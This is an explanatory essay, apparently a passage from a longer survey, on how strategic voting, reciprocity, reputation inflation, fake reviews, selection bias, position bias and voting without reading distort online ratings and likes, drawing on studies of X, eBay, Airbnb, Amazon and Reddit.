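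Suppose average likes rise from 600 to 660 (10%) on politicians' posts and from 2,000 to 2,100 (5%) on singers' posts. Dividing 1.10 by 1.05 gives about 1.048, so likes on the politicians' posts have risen by about 4.8% relative to the singers'. Researchers attribute this 4.8% to hiding the names, assuming that likes for the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. They can't test this "parallel trends" assumption directly, but they can check whether likes for the two groups changed by similar percentages before the names were hidden.

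The estimated effect was a relative rise of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.3% to a rise of 4.4%. Chuai and colleagues treated changes within 1% in either direction as too small to matter, and concluded that there was truly no effect. The interval is too wide to support that conclusion because it extends beyond 1% in both directions, but it does make a large overall rise unlikely.

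The debate could have distorted this comparison by drawing more people to political posts. The researchers largely addressed this problem by comparing likes with reposts, since a larger audience should increase both. Likes fell by 1% relative to reposts, with an interval from a 2.5% fall to a 0.5% rise. The two had not moved perfectly in parallel beforehand, differing by more than 4% in two of the earlier weeks, but the result held when the researchers allowed for such deviations.

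The comparison with reposts also helps to explain some exceptions. Likes rose by 6.4% on extremists' posts and by 12.6% on left-leaning influencers' posts, relative to the safer accounts. Neither group's likes rose detectably relative to its reposts, so these posts had probably become more popular for reasons unrelated to privacy.

These results count against the idea that embarrassment had been holding back a large share of likes on political posts. Chuai and colleagues designed the study to look for embarrassment, but the results are also relevant to display. If many people had liked politicians' posts to show other users their loyalty, hiding their names should have reduced likes. A net fall of more than 2.5% relative to reposts looks unlikely, so display to other users probably wasn't a major source of these likes, unless new likes from people who had previously been too embarrassed offset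 the loss. For example, the total would stay the same if 5% of likes disappeared with their audience and these people added the same number. The researchers could not rule this out because they had counts of likes, not records of what individual users did.

Authors could still see who had liked their posts, so likes could still express loyalty to the author. That probably matters little for the accounts in the study, because politicians' posts received an average of about 675 likes and political influencers' posts over 6,000, and few authors are likely to read that many names. It could matter much more when a friend posts about politics to fifty people, but the study didn't include posts of that kind. Its results also don't show whether people who keep their support secret use likes to express it to themselves.

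Many users may not have known that likes had become private. In the researchers' survey of X users, 46.5% said they first learned of the change from the survey. Users who still think likes are public have no reason to behave differently, so a real effect among informed users would look much smaller across all users. The researchers repeated the analysis with four weeks of posts starting in the sixteenth week, after people had more time to find out, and again found no detectable rise. Bots and very active users also give a large share of likes on X, which makes changes among ordinary users harder to see.

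The survey asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to like posts on various topics in public and in private. The average for abortion rose from 35.5 in public to 40.3 in private, and the average for immigration from 38.6 to 43.7. Chuai and colleagues played down these increases because the confidence intervals for the public and private averages overlap. But the same people gave both answers, so the better test is how much each person's answer changed. On every controversial topic, the average change was small but statistically significant. The average for pop culture also rose by 3.7 points, although liking a post about it rarely risks anyone's reputation. The averages for art and hunger charities barely changed.

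The largest increase was for an adult-content account, from 12.9 to 22.9. But likes on OnlyFans performers' posts did not detectably rise when X hid the names of people who liked posts, perhaps because people who already follow these performers are less easily embarrassed than the average respondent. The survey averages also can't show how many respondents became less willing to like a post in private, as people who wanted an audience might.

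## Votes cast to change a score or win something in return

Strategic voters choose a vote for its effect on a score, a ranking or another person's behaviour, rather than to express their opinion. Someone who thinks a holiday flat deserves four stars might give it one star to lower an average that looks too high, or five stars because the owner has not rated them yet and they want a good rating in return.

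### How far one rating moves an average

If n people have rated an item and their average is m, a new rating r changes the average by

(r − m) / (n + 1).

Suppose Priya thinks a café deserves 4 stars, and all nine earlier customers gave it 5. An honest 4 would lower the average to 4.9, while a 1 would lower it to 4.6. If the nine customers had averaged 3 instead, an honest 4 would raise the average to 3.1 and a 5 would raise it to 3.2. In both cases, an exaggerated rating brings the average closer to 4 than an honest one does.

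If Priya gives 1 star instead of her honest 4, the average ends up 3/(n + 1) stars lower than it otherwise would, where n is the number of earlier ratings, whatever their average was. That is 0.3 stars after nine ratings and 0.003 after 999. A site that rounds to one decimal place would usually show no difference after 999 ratings, so even a mild dislike of lying should be enough for Priya to give the 4.

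If n earlier ratings average m, Priya would have to give 4 + n(4 − m) to bring the average to exactly 4. She should give a 3 after one 5, a 2 after two 5s, and a 1 after three. After more 5s than that, even a 1 leaves the average above 4. A purely strategic rater therefore gives more extreme ratings as the number of raters grows, but those ratings have less effect on the average.

If everyone thought the café deserved 4, votes like this would bring the average to 4, and later customers could just give 4. Exaggeration lasts longer when people disagree. Suppose half the customers think the café deserves 2 and half think it deserves 4. With the average near 3, the first group gives 1 and the second gives 5. The average stays near 3, as it would with honest ratings, but readers who saw the individual ratings, mostly 1s and 5s, would wrongly conclude that people either love the café or hate it.

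### Whether later raters compensate

There is some evidence that people respond to the current average, at least when deciding whether to rate. Wu and Huberman (2008), in *Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization*, studied 16,454 popular books on Amazon with at least 20 ratings each. On average, the twentieth rating was about 0.4 stars lower than the first. Later ratings also differed more from the average displayed at the time. If people had rated independently, that gap would normally have shrunk as the average became more reliable.

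Wu and Huberman's tentative explanation uses the formula above. Amazon reviews took effort to write (they averaged 181.5 words), and people may write one only if their rating will noticeably move the average score. Someone who agrees with a hundred earlier five-star reviews has little reason to add another, but someone who disagrees can still shift the score a little.

This would be a strategic decision about whether to rate, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. A reader who gives an overpraised book 3 stars may think it deserves exactly 3. Later reviewers may also simply be different people from earlier ones, as Wu and Huberman acknowledge. (The next section deals with who chooses to rate.)

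They tested the explanation on the film site IMDb, where people could give a star rating with or without a written comment. They took 50 of the highest-rated films released since 2000 and 50 of the lowest-rated. People who wrote comments gave the high-rated films lower ratings than raters as a whole did, and the low-rated films higher ones. So people who disagreed with the prevailing rating were more willing to make the effort to comment. But a comment presumably gave a rating no extra weight in the average, so a wish to move the score doesn't explain why they wrote one. The commenters may have wanted to persuade other viewers.

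Wu and Huberman also mention Jyte, a site where people could agree or disagree with a claim in one click. They saw strong polarization there instead of compensation, and suggest this may be because voting took little effort. Their Amazon result may therefore not apply well to likes and upvotes.

### Ratings given in return

People can also give a good rating to get one in return. Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and the site published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could see the other's rating and give the same one back.

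Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries. Roughly 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in about 49% of transactions (0.7 × 0.7), but both did in 64%. Sellers left a rating 87.4% of the time when the buyer had already left one, and 51.4% when the buyer had not.

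The two ratings also tended to match, with a correlation of 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Matching alone doesn't show retaliation, because a deal that goes wrong may leave both people unhappy, but in that case it shouldn't matter much who rates first. Where both left a problematic rating (negative, neutral or later withdrawn), the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating did so a median of 0.77 days after a negative one from the buyer, compared with 2.98 days after a positive one.

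Such exchanges made up less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left a rating. The threat of retaliation probably did more damage, because a buyer who expects it can leave no rating at all. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood (2008) that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay transactions. In one sample from eBay's US site, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were problematic. The gap is large, though the 21% estimate depends on assumptions about buyers who left no rating.

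Reciprocity also had the benefit of encouraging satisfied buyers to rate deals they might otherwise have skipped, because sellers often promised a good rating in return for one.

eBay was considering two changes. It could hide each rating until both people had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed (a "blind" system), or it could keep the old ratings and add more detailed ones that only buyers gave. Bolton and colleagues compared both with the old system in a laboratory market, where 192 students traded for real money over 60 rounds. In each round buyers bid for an item, the winner paid automatically, and the seller then chose what quality to deliver, from 0 to 100%. Since buyers had no way to cheat, sellers had no honest reason to rate them negatively.

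In the blind system, the share of buyers leaving a rating fell from about 80% to 68%, and the share of sellers from about 60% to 34%. But after adjusting for quality, price and other factors, buyers who did leave a rating were about 8 percentage points more likely to make it neutral or negative under either new system than under the old one. This difference came mainly from deals where the seller delivered between 40% and 99% of full quality.

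Scores became more informative as a result. A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under the old system and about 80% under either new system. Total gains from trade were 27% higher with the detailed ratings. They were 16% higher with the blind system, but that difference could easily have been chance.

eBay chose the detailed ratings. Buyers could now give a seller 1 to 5 stars on matters such as the accuracy of the description and the speed of shipping, and sellers saw only averages. Researchers could therefore compare what the same buyer said openly and anonymously. Among buyers whose detailed ratings averaged 1, the worst possible score, about 15% still gave the seller a positive public rating. Among those whose detailed ratings averaged 2, 30% did.

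These buyers had good reason to avoid giving negative public ratings. When a buyer's detailed ratings averaged 1, the seller responded with a negative rating in 0.4% of cases if the buyer's public rating was positive and in 46.8% if it was negative.

### Hiding reviews on Airbnb

In May and June 2014, Airbnb ran a test in which some guests and hosts couldn't see each other's reviews until both had submitted one or the time limit had passed. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) compared them with guests and hosts who could see each other's reviews immediately, in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*.

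Hiding the reviews lowered the share of guests' ratings that were five stars from 74% to 73%, while the share of guests' reviews with negative text, as classified by software, rose from 13% to 14%. One-star ratings from guests also fell by 31%, presumably because guests could no longer punish a host for a bad review (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020, *Tit for Tat?*). Hiding reviews thus seems to have removed some undeserved praise and some undeserved criticism, which have opposite effects on the average rating from guests, and that average fell by only 0.25%.

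The freelance programming site RentACoder had seen a similar change when it switched to a blind system in 2005. According to Bolton and colleagues, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, while average ratings did not change significantly. A steady average is therefore poor evidence that people weren't trading favours or insults.

In the laboratory people left fewer ratings when they couldn't see the other person's, but on Airbnb they left more. Curiosity is one likely reason for the increase on Airbnb, since submitting a review was the quickest way to read the other person's. After the other person had reviewed them, guests in the blind group were 39% more likely than those in the control group to submit their own review within a day, and hosts were 74% more likely.

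Airbnb introduced the system for everyone in July 2014, with a 14-day limit. The company explained that people who left honest criticism worried about getting "an unfairly critical review in response", according to VentureBeat's *Airbnb tweaks review system so guests don't fear retaliation from hosts*.

However, Fradkin and colleagues found that the more candid reviews did not reduce adverse selection, which is customers' inability to tell good hosts from bad ones before they book. A later article, *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, found no effect on market outcomes even in large samples. The laboratory gains may have been large because sellers there could deliver almost nothing and negative ratings were common. Reviews on Airbnb changed by about one percentage point, which gave later guests little new information.

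That article also describes a separate experiment in which paid reviews were more negative than unpaid ones but less closely related to quality.

### Reputation inflation

Ratings can rise over time even if nobody fears retaliation, because raters may not want to hurt the person they are rating. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had become substantially more positive over time in five online marketplaces. Holtz and Fradkin report that by 2014, 80.7% of ratings on Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, were between 4.75 and 5 stars.

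Suppose most freelancers average 4.5. Employers will then read a 4 as a warning. A fairly satisfied employer knows this and gives 4.7 so the freelancer won't lose work. If enough employers do the same, the usual rating rises to 4.7 and a 4.5 becomes a warning. The next fairly satisfied employer has to give more than 4.7 to be kind. Ratings can keep rising this way until almost everyone has nearly full marks.

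Filippas and colleagues set this out in a formal model, which mainly assumes that future customers' inferences determine which ratings count as bad, and that giving a bad rating is unpleasant for the rater, who might feel guilty or receive an angry message. Both assumptions can hold even if everyone understands what the stars originally meant.

Ratings become less informative as they bunch together. If 80.7% of ratings are within a quarter star of the maximum, two ratings picked at random would both fall in that range about 65% of the time (0.807²). Someone comparing two freelancers by their ratings would often learn very little. People new to the site are even worse off because they may think 4.5 is a good score.

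Ratings may also rise because the work gets better or because bad freelancers leave. To separate these causes from lower standards, the researchers compared public ratings with other measures of satisfaction that were less prone to inflation. In a 2017 version of the paper, Filippas and colleagues attributed at least 35–45% of the increase to lower standards, so real improvement could account for more than half of it.

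Their most direct evidence comes from a new feedback system in which employers initially rated freelancers in private. Employers were candid at first, but scores began to inflate when the feedback suddenly became public. Better work is unlikely to explain a rise that began with that change.

Filippas and colleagues point out that ratings work because they can harm the person rated, which is also why raters are reluctant to give low ones. Even if a platform keeps feedback secret and uses it only to decide whom to recommend, employers may become more lenient if freelancers work out that a private complaint loses them jobs.

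Ratings should be less inflated where a bad rating does little harm. A downvote on Reddit takes one point from a stranger, so voters have less reason to be lenient than when a bad rating could reduce someone's income.

### Organised votes and purchased reviews

A large number of earlier ratings protects a score against one strategic voter, but not against many who act together. If k people all give the rating r, they change the average by

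k(r − m) / (n + k).

If a film has 800 ratings with an average of 4.5 stars, one new 1-star rating lowers the average by about 0.004. Two hundred new 1-star ratings lower it by 0.7, to 3.8.

Review bombing is a sudden mass of low ratings, often in protest. Sunder, Kim and Yorkston (2019), in *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings*, cite the last episode of *Game of Thrones* on IMDb and *Star Wars: The Last Jedi* on Rotten Tomatoes as examples. They think organised voting, or "vote brigading", may explain some of the low ratings, but they attribute much of the problem to the way online opinions form. A sudden fall in a score doesn't show how many voters coordinated, because thousands of people can be disappointed by the same episode on the same evening.

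In a vote ring, people agree to vote for each other. Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of the research, describes a version that Dini and Spagnolo documented on eBay. Sellers listed fictitious goods for as little as ten cents so that they and the supposed buyers could exchange positive ratings. Sometimes nobody paid or shipped anything. (Groups can also manipulate the public votes that rank language models.)

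Sellers can also buy reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) describes how Amazon sellers recruit people in private Facebook groups to buy a product and give it five stars, then refund the price outside Amazon. Amazon labels the review a "verified purchase" because the reviewer did buy the product.

The researchers identified products whose sellers bought reviews this way and tracked their ratings and sales ranks. The products came from many categories, and some already had many reviews and high averages. According to Sterner's summary, their ratings and review counts rose only briefly, but their sales ranks improved for longer. Because sellers might buy reviews just when they expect sales to grow, the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020 as a natural experiment. They compared products that lost their fake reviews quickly with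 products that kept them longer, and concluded that the manipulation had a large causal effect on sales.

Nobody knows precisely how common fake reviews are. Sterner's July 2026 survey gives a range of 5% to 33%, depending on the platform and the method of detection, but the range comes from earlier studies and both ends are poorly supported. The 33% is what one article called the "general ballpark figure". The 5% is the share of reviews that researchers couldn't match to a purchase at a clothing company, and some of those reviewers were among the company's best customers.

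Estimates from studies that tried to detect fakes mostly fall in between. One study estimated that up to about 6% of hotel reviews were fake, another that 10.3% of the Amazon reviews it examined were manipulated, and a third that 11–15% of reviews on UK shopping sites were fake. Yelp's filter set aside 16% of its restaurant reviews. Detection misses convincing fakes and flags some honest reviews, so these figures could be too high or too low. One study found that the Chinese marketplace Taobao caught and penalised only 2.2% of sellers who paid for fake transactions.

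The figures may also be out of date, because language models have made convincing fake reviews much easier to write. Sterner cites an experiment in which people could not tell AI-written restaurant reviews from real ones. Detection software has improved too, and one system based on language models exceeded 90% accuracy on reviews already known to be genuine or deceptive. Its accuracy on Amazon or Yelp could be quite different, since sellers there can keep rewriting a review until it passes.

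### Protest votes, tactical votes and fake votes

A wave of one-star ratings may contain different kinds of votes. Suppose a publisher doubles the price of a video game. Omar owns the game, is furious about the price and gives it 1 star. Lena also owns it and thinks it deserves 3, but she gives it 1 to bring down its average of 4.5. A third person, who has never played it, gives it 1 star from each of twenty accounts.

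Omar's vote is a sincere protest. It may not help much if a reader wants to know whether the game is fun, but deleting it would suppress a real customer's complaint. The site could instead ask about price separately, as eBay asked buyers about shipping charges, so readers could see both opinions.

Lena has a real opinion but misreported it. Checking her identity or her purchase wouldn't help, because both are genuine. The site has to change what she knows or what she can gain. If it hides the average until she has voted, she can't be sure which way to exaggerate. Blind reviews help in the same way where people might trade ratings, and private reviews help where raters are too kind.

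Sites need to detect and penalize fake voting like that of the twenty accounts. Collecting more ratings is a poor remedy, because fake votes usually push a score in one direction and don't cancel out as random errors do. Requiring proof of purchase makes fake reviews more expensive, and researchers have looked for fakes by comparing sites with and without this requirement. Sterner describes how Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotel reviews on Tripadvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, which required a booking. They found signs that hotels with competitors nearby attracted more fake negative reviews on Tripadvisor.

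Sterner warns that strict checks, such as requiring proof of purchase, reduce the number of people who rate, which makes scores less precise and may make the remaining raters less representative. These checks also fail to catch Amazon's refunded reviewers, who are real people with real accounts and purchases but false ratings.

Filters that look for unusual ratings can remove sincere ones too. Discarding every one-star rating from the week of the price rise would remove the twenty fakes and Lena's exaggeration, but also Omar's complaint and the ratings of anyone who bought the game that week and thought it was terrible.

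## Who votes, and how much they read first

Even if the game's publisher removed every fake and exaggerated rating, the average would reflect only the players who chose to rate the game, and they may differ from those who didn't. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the people who vote, or the items they vote on, differ systematically from the rest.

### How few people vote

Online communities usually have many more readers than contributors. A common rule of thumb for Wikipedia is that for every 90 people who only read, 9 edit and 1 creates something new. The user survey in *Evolution of Reddit* (2014) also found that readers far outnumber the people who submit posts.

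Many people rarely vote, even though voting is much easier than writing. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) studied 309 Reddit users who installed a browser extension that recorded their clicks, page loads and votes for a year. About half of them voted in less than 1% of their interactions. Heavier users cast more votes, but voting made up roughly the same share of their activity. Someone who uses Reddit ten times as much as another person therefore has roughly ten times the influence on its scores.

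These participants all had Reddit accounts and had volunteered to let researchers record their clicks. Readers without an account can't vote, so the share of all readers who vote is probably even smaller.

Low participation also makes it harder to compare scores over time. *Evolution of Reddit* treats a rising average score per post as a sign that users had become less critical, but a growing number of voters could also raise the average. If 60% of voters upvote a post and the rest downvote it, its score is 2 with ten voters and 200 with a thousand.

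An average star rating doesn't have this problem. It can be accurate even if only 1% of customers rate, as long as their opinions resemble everyone else's, but often they don't.

### Why star ratings form a J

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected more than four million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. In each category, between 72% and 78% of the reviews gave 4 or 5 stars. Plotted from one star to five, the ratings roughly formed a J, with some ones, few ratings in the middle and many fives. Even products that averaged about 3 stars had this pattern. Their average came from customers who loved or hated them, and few thought they deserved a 3.

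Hu and colleagues attribute the J-shaped distribution of ratings to selection at two stages. People mostly buy things they expect to like, so many of those who would have given a low rating never buy the product, which makes the ratings more favourable. Among buyers, people with strong opinions are more likely to write a review, so many moderate ratings are missing. Extreme tastes or exaggeration by reviewers could also produce this shape.

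Ratings come from people who chose to buy the product, but that isn't always a problem for the reader. A singer's fan may want to know what other fans thought of the new album, but someone buying it for a friend who has never heard the singer should be more careful. Both would be misled if the fans who found the album just all right didn't rate it.

In the researchers' model, a person buys a product if its value to them is at least its price, and reviews it if that value is either below a lower cutoff or above an upper one. The average review matches the product's true quality only if the missing low opinions and the missing middling ones happen to balance. Raising the price drives away the buyers who value the product least, so the average review rises although the product is no better. (In practice, a higher price may also annoy the customers who still buy it.)

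In *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, Li and Hitt (2007) point out that early buyers may have different preferences from later ones, and that readers of early reviews may not correct for the difference. For example, a book's rating can fall after its first month because the author's fans bought it first.

### What happened when everyone was asked

To see what ratings look like when reviewers don't select themselves, Hu and colleagues gave 66 students the same music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, and asked all of them to review it on a website that resembled Amazon's. The 60 who did gave it an average of 3.12 stars, compared with 3.54 on Amazon. About 10% of them gave it 1 or 5 stars, whereas more than 60% of Amazon's reviewers did. Students who felt more passionate about their rating also said they would be more willing to post it on Amazon (r = 0.62).

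The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one CD, on students who had not bought it. The difference between the two averages therefore reflects both kinds of selection. The students may also have felt less strongly about a CD that a researcher handed them than fans do about one they chose.

Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl separated the two stages better, in research described in Columbia Business School's *Why online reviews are mainly positive*. They asked some students to review the last restaurant they had visited or the last book they had read. Others reviewed a restaurant or book that they had already reviewed or would be most likely to review. The second group gave more 1s and 5s, while the first group's most common rating was 4. Since all the students had eaten at the restaurant or read the book they reviewed, selection at purchase can't explain the difference.

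The same researchers examined over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. The J-shaped distribution was common but not universal, and extreme ratings were more common on platforms where each person reviewed few items. On Yelp, one- and five-star ratings made up about 57% of infrequent reviewers' ratings and 36% of frequent reviewers' ratings of the same restaurants. Frequent reviewers may be more moderate people, but the experiment suggests that choosing what to review also matters.

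Columbia Business School passes on the researchers' advice to pay more attention to the number of reviews than to the ratings. This makes sense if satisfied customers write most of the reviews, because a product with many reviews then has many satisfied customers. But it also has many customers overall, so the advice favours products that are already popular or well advertised.

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) found that shoppers make some allowance for selection by considering features of the ratings besides the average, but can't fully correct for either kind of selection.

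*Extremity Bias in Online Reviews* proposes another explanation for the shortage of moderate reviews, which is that people with moderate experiences lose interest in reviewing sooner than people with very good or very bad ones. If so, asking people for reviews should bring in more moderate ones, especially if the request comes early.

Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, tested the effect of asking a hotel group's guests for reviews. The hotels surveyed guests privately about their satisfaction, then invited a random selection of respondents to post a public review. Karaman could therefore see how satisfied guests were even if they never posted. Without an invitation, very dissatisfied guests were the most likely to post, followed by very satisfied guests and then those in between. Invitations made everyone more likely to post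 but had the largest effect on guests with moderate experiences.

The invited guests' ratings were more representative, but invited and uninvited reviews both overstated average satisfaction by the same amount. This comparison excludes guests who ignored the private survey, so their satisfaction remains unknown.

### A worked example

Reviews were too favourable even though the angriest guests were the most likely to write them. This can happen if far more guests are pleased than angry.

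Let n(s) be the number of users who honestly think an item deserves s stars, and p(s) their propensity to rate it. The average that readers see will be about

observed average = Σ s × n(s) × p(s) / Σ n(s) × p(s),

where Σ means adding up over all the star levels. Each opinion counts in proportion to how many people hold it and how likely they are to report it.

Suppose 100 people listen to a podcast:

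| Honest opinion | Listeners | Propensity | Expected ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased (5 stars) | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| Indifferent (3 stars) | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Angry (1 star) | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Suppose 30 of 100 listeners would give 5 stars, 60 would give 3 and 10 would give 1. If everyone rated, the average would be 3.4 stars. If only 12, 3 and 5 people from those groups rate, the average is 3.7. That is 0.3 stars too high, even though nobody lied and the angry listeners were the most likely to rate. The distribution is even more misleading, because 60% of listeners are indifferent but only 15% of the ratings are 3 stars.

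The gap between the observed average and the true one equals

covariance of propensity and opinion / average propensity.

Covariance measures how far two things rise and fall together. Here it is 0.06, and dividing it by the average propensity of 0.2 gives 0.3. If every listener had a 20% chance of rating, there would still be about 20 ratings, but the covariance would be zero and the average rating would be about 3.4.

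A larger audience doesn't correct the selection bias. With 100,000 listeners and the same propensities to rate, there would be about 20,000 ratings, still averaging 3.7. Sterner warns that collecting more reviews reduces random error but may increase selection bias.

Selection can hide a difference between two items. Suppose one podcast averages 3.7 stars only because listeners who liked it were more likely to rate it. Of another podcast's 100 listeners, 70 think it deserves 4 stars and 30 think it deserves 3. If 10% of each group rate it, its average is also 3.7, which matches its listeners' average opinion. The two podcasts appear equally good, although listeners think more highly of the second on average.

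The bias can change direction even if nobody's opinion changes. If all ten angry listeners rated the first podcast, its average would fall from 3.7 to 3.16, below the true average of 3.4.

### Ratings missing not at random

Statisticians call ratings "missing not at random" when the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for the observed data. Suppose older listeners rate fewer songs than younger ones, regardless of what they think of the songs. A music service that knows its listeners' ages can correct for this by giving older listeners' ratings more weight. But if listeners of all ages don't rate songs that bore them, the service has no record of their boredom. To correct for that, it needs either more data or an assumption about the missing ratings, as a later section on methods explains.

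In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) collected some of the ratings that would normally be missing. In 2006 they asked users of Yahoo's online radio service to rate ten songs each, chosen at random from a list of 1,000. Fours and fives were many times rarer among these ratings than among those the same people had previously chosen to give.

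Participants had sometimes rated the same song both on the radio and in the study, and in these roughly 1,700 cases the two ratings agreed well, so people had not become harsher for the study. The overall difference between radio and study ratings came mainly from which songs people had rated. Part of it arose because listeners could influence the station to play songs they liked, much as people choose which products to buy.

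The study's survey suggests that people's opinion of a song also affects whether they rate it. About 94% of participants said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. These are self-reports, and the main analysis included only people who had already rated at least ten of the songs on the list, which leaves out people who hardly ever rate anything.

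Selection also makes it hard to tell how well recommendation software works. Developers often test the software by hiding some of the ratings and checking how well it predicts them. If people chose which songs to rate, good results don't show that the software can predict their opinions of the songs they didn't rate.

*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) reports lower prediction errors on Yahoo's randomly collected ratings than on its self-selected ones, although there were far fewer random ratings. The researchers tested each set of predictions on ratings of the same kind, so the lower errors don't prove that the random ratings were better to learn from. The random ratings may have been easier to predict because so few were high.

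### Voting and sharing without opening the link

Even people who vote may know little about the item. Glenski and colleagues' extension recorded what participants did before voting. Participants voted on 41,540 Reddit posts, 73% of them without first opening the content or the comments. About 31% of voters opened one or the other first for less than a fifth of their votes, and only 17% did so for at least four fifths. Frequent voters were no more likely than occasional ones to vote without looking.

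The 73% probably overstates how many people voted without reading first. Someone might have read a news article that morning and upvoted it when it appeared on Reddit, or opened the post earlier on a phone that didn't have the extension. Some posts are just a joke in the title, with nothing more to read.

The figure also excludes comments, which received about four and a half times as many votes as posts. Reddit displays most comments in full, so someone who votes on one has at least had the text on screen. Posts matter more, however, for what appears on the front page.

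Research on Facebook found a similar figure for sharing links. Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. Users had not clicked on about 75% of the links they forwarded. Sharing without clicking was more common for extreme political content and for content that matched the user's own politics. Partisans also did it more than politically neutral users.

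The researchers conclude that the spread of political content depends on "superficial processing of headlines and blurbs". That is plausible, but the fact that someone didn't click a link doesn't show how carefully they thought, and some people may have read the article before they saw it on Facebook. According to Penn State, the researchers expect similar results on other platforms, though their data covered only Facebook.

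Unlike an anonymous upvote, a share usually puts the user's name next to the article and shows it to their friends, which might make people more careful. If people share articles without reading them, it wouldn't be surprising if they also like them without reading, but the Facebook data don't measure likes.

Attention may also fade during a browsing session. Among Reddit users whose sessions mostly lasted more than 53 minutes, Glenski and colleagues found that posts upvoted early in a session went on to gain more points than posts upvoted later. Tired users may be worse at spotting posts that others will like. But users also see different posts as a session goes on, and the researchers could not rule out other causes.

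### Habit

A person who votes or shares out of habit may respond to the button more than to the content. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, argue that social media rewards people for sharing things that attract attention, until cues on the platform make them share automatically. According to a university statement by Madrid (2023), the 15% of participants with the strongest habits spread about 30% to 40% of the false news.

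This research also measured sharing, at least some of it hypothetical. In the second of its four studies, 839 people looked at 16 headlines, half of them false, and said whether they would share each one on Facebook. They also rated how much they agreed with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do without thinking".

People who share more of everything will tend to share more false news, so the 30% to 40% doesn't by itself show that habit makes people worse at telling true from false. Ceylan and colleagues did report that habitual sharers distinguished less well between the two, but Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, a 2025 review of the second study, found serious problems with the evidence. Some figures that looked like counts of what people shared were predictions from a statistical model, and for the most habitual sharers these differed from the actual data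 by 15 to 24 percentage points. The study also described a group of "weak" habitual sharers whose habit scores would have to be below the lowest possible score.

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and the researchers did not check for careless answers. People who clicked at random would have seemed unable to tell true headlines from false ones. They would also have seemed fairly habitual, because most other participants had very low habit scores. The original researchers dispute how serious these problems are and say they have found the same pattern many times, including in later work with quality checks. Habitual sharing may well be real, but this study is weak evidence of how much difference it makes.

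If people also often vote out of habit, the effect on scores depends on which posts those people see. Someone who likes every post in their feed adds one like to each, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. But a post that reaches a thousand such people will have a thousand more likes than an equally good post that reaches none of them.

### Position

Items near the top of a list get more votes partly because more people see them, an effect called position bias. Glenski and colleagues found that participants were about four times as likely to interact with the top post on a Reddit page as with the tenth.

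Top posts may also be better, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much position matters. The page break is a better test. Reddit showed 25 posts per page by default, and participants were much less likely to open the 26th post than the 25th. Adjacent posts should be about equally good on average, so most of this drop must come from the extra click needed to reach the next page. *The Ranking Effect* moved the same posts up and down a feed, and its results also support an effect of position.

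Suppose two posts are equally good, and 4% of the people who see either one upvote it. If 1,000 people see the post at the top and 250 see the post in tenth place, they get 40 and 10 upvotes. Reddit uses votes to rank posts, so the first post is likely to stay near the top, where still more people will see it. A small early lead can grow in this way even if the site hides the scores. (The next section covers what happens when people can see them.)

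Dividing votes by views would show that both posts appealed to 4% of their viewers. This comparison would be less reliable if the two posts had different kinds of viewers. People who scroll as far as the tenth post may be more patient or more interested in the subject than those who stop at the first, and may also be easier to please.

### What a vote on a headline can tell

Someone who reads only the headline before voting can usually still judge the topic. A member of a gardening forum, for example, can tell that a post about football doesn't belong there. If a vote means "show me more of this kind of content", as it does on Codidact, reading the headline may be enough. Stack Internal asks voters to reward research effort, which they can't assess from a title.

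Headlines can give some indication of whether a story is true. Participants in the second study by Ceylan and colleagues saw only headlines and were still more willing to share the true ones. But the study compared plainly true and false claims. A headline helps much less in choosing between a careful and a sloppy article on the same subject.

Suppose two articles have equally appealing headlines. Among people who read them before voting, 80% upvote the good article and 40% upvote the bad one. Among people who vote on the headline alone, 70% upvote each. If 73% of voters don't open the article, as on Reddit, the good article gets 72.7% upvotes overall and the bad one gets 61.9%. The good article still leads, but by about 11 percentage points, compared with 40 among readers.

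With a more attractive headline, the bad article could move slightly ahead. It would get 72.9% upvotes if 85% of the people who read only the headline upvoted it. Readers who discovered how bad it was could warn others in the comments, but Glenski and colleagues found that people rarely opened the comments before voting.

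## How visible scores change later votes and posts

Herding, the influence of visible earlier votes on later ones, is hard to detect in ordinary data. A post with ten early upvotes may do well later because people saw those upvotes, or because the post was good. Researchers can separate the two explanations by adding early votes to randomly chosen posts.

### One random vote

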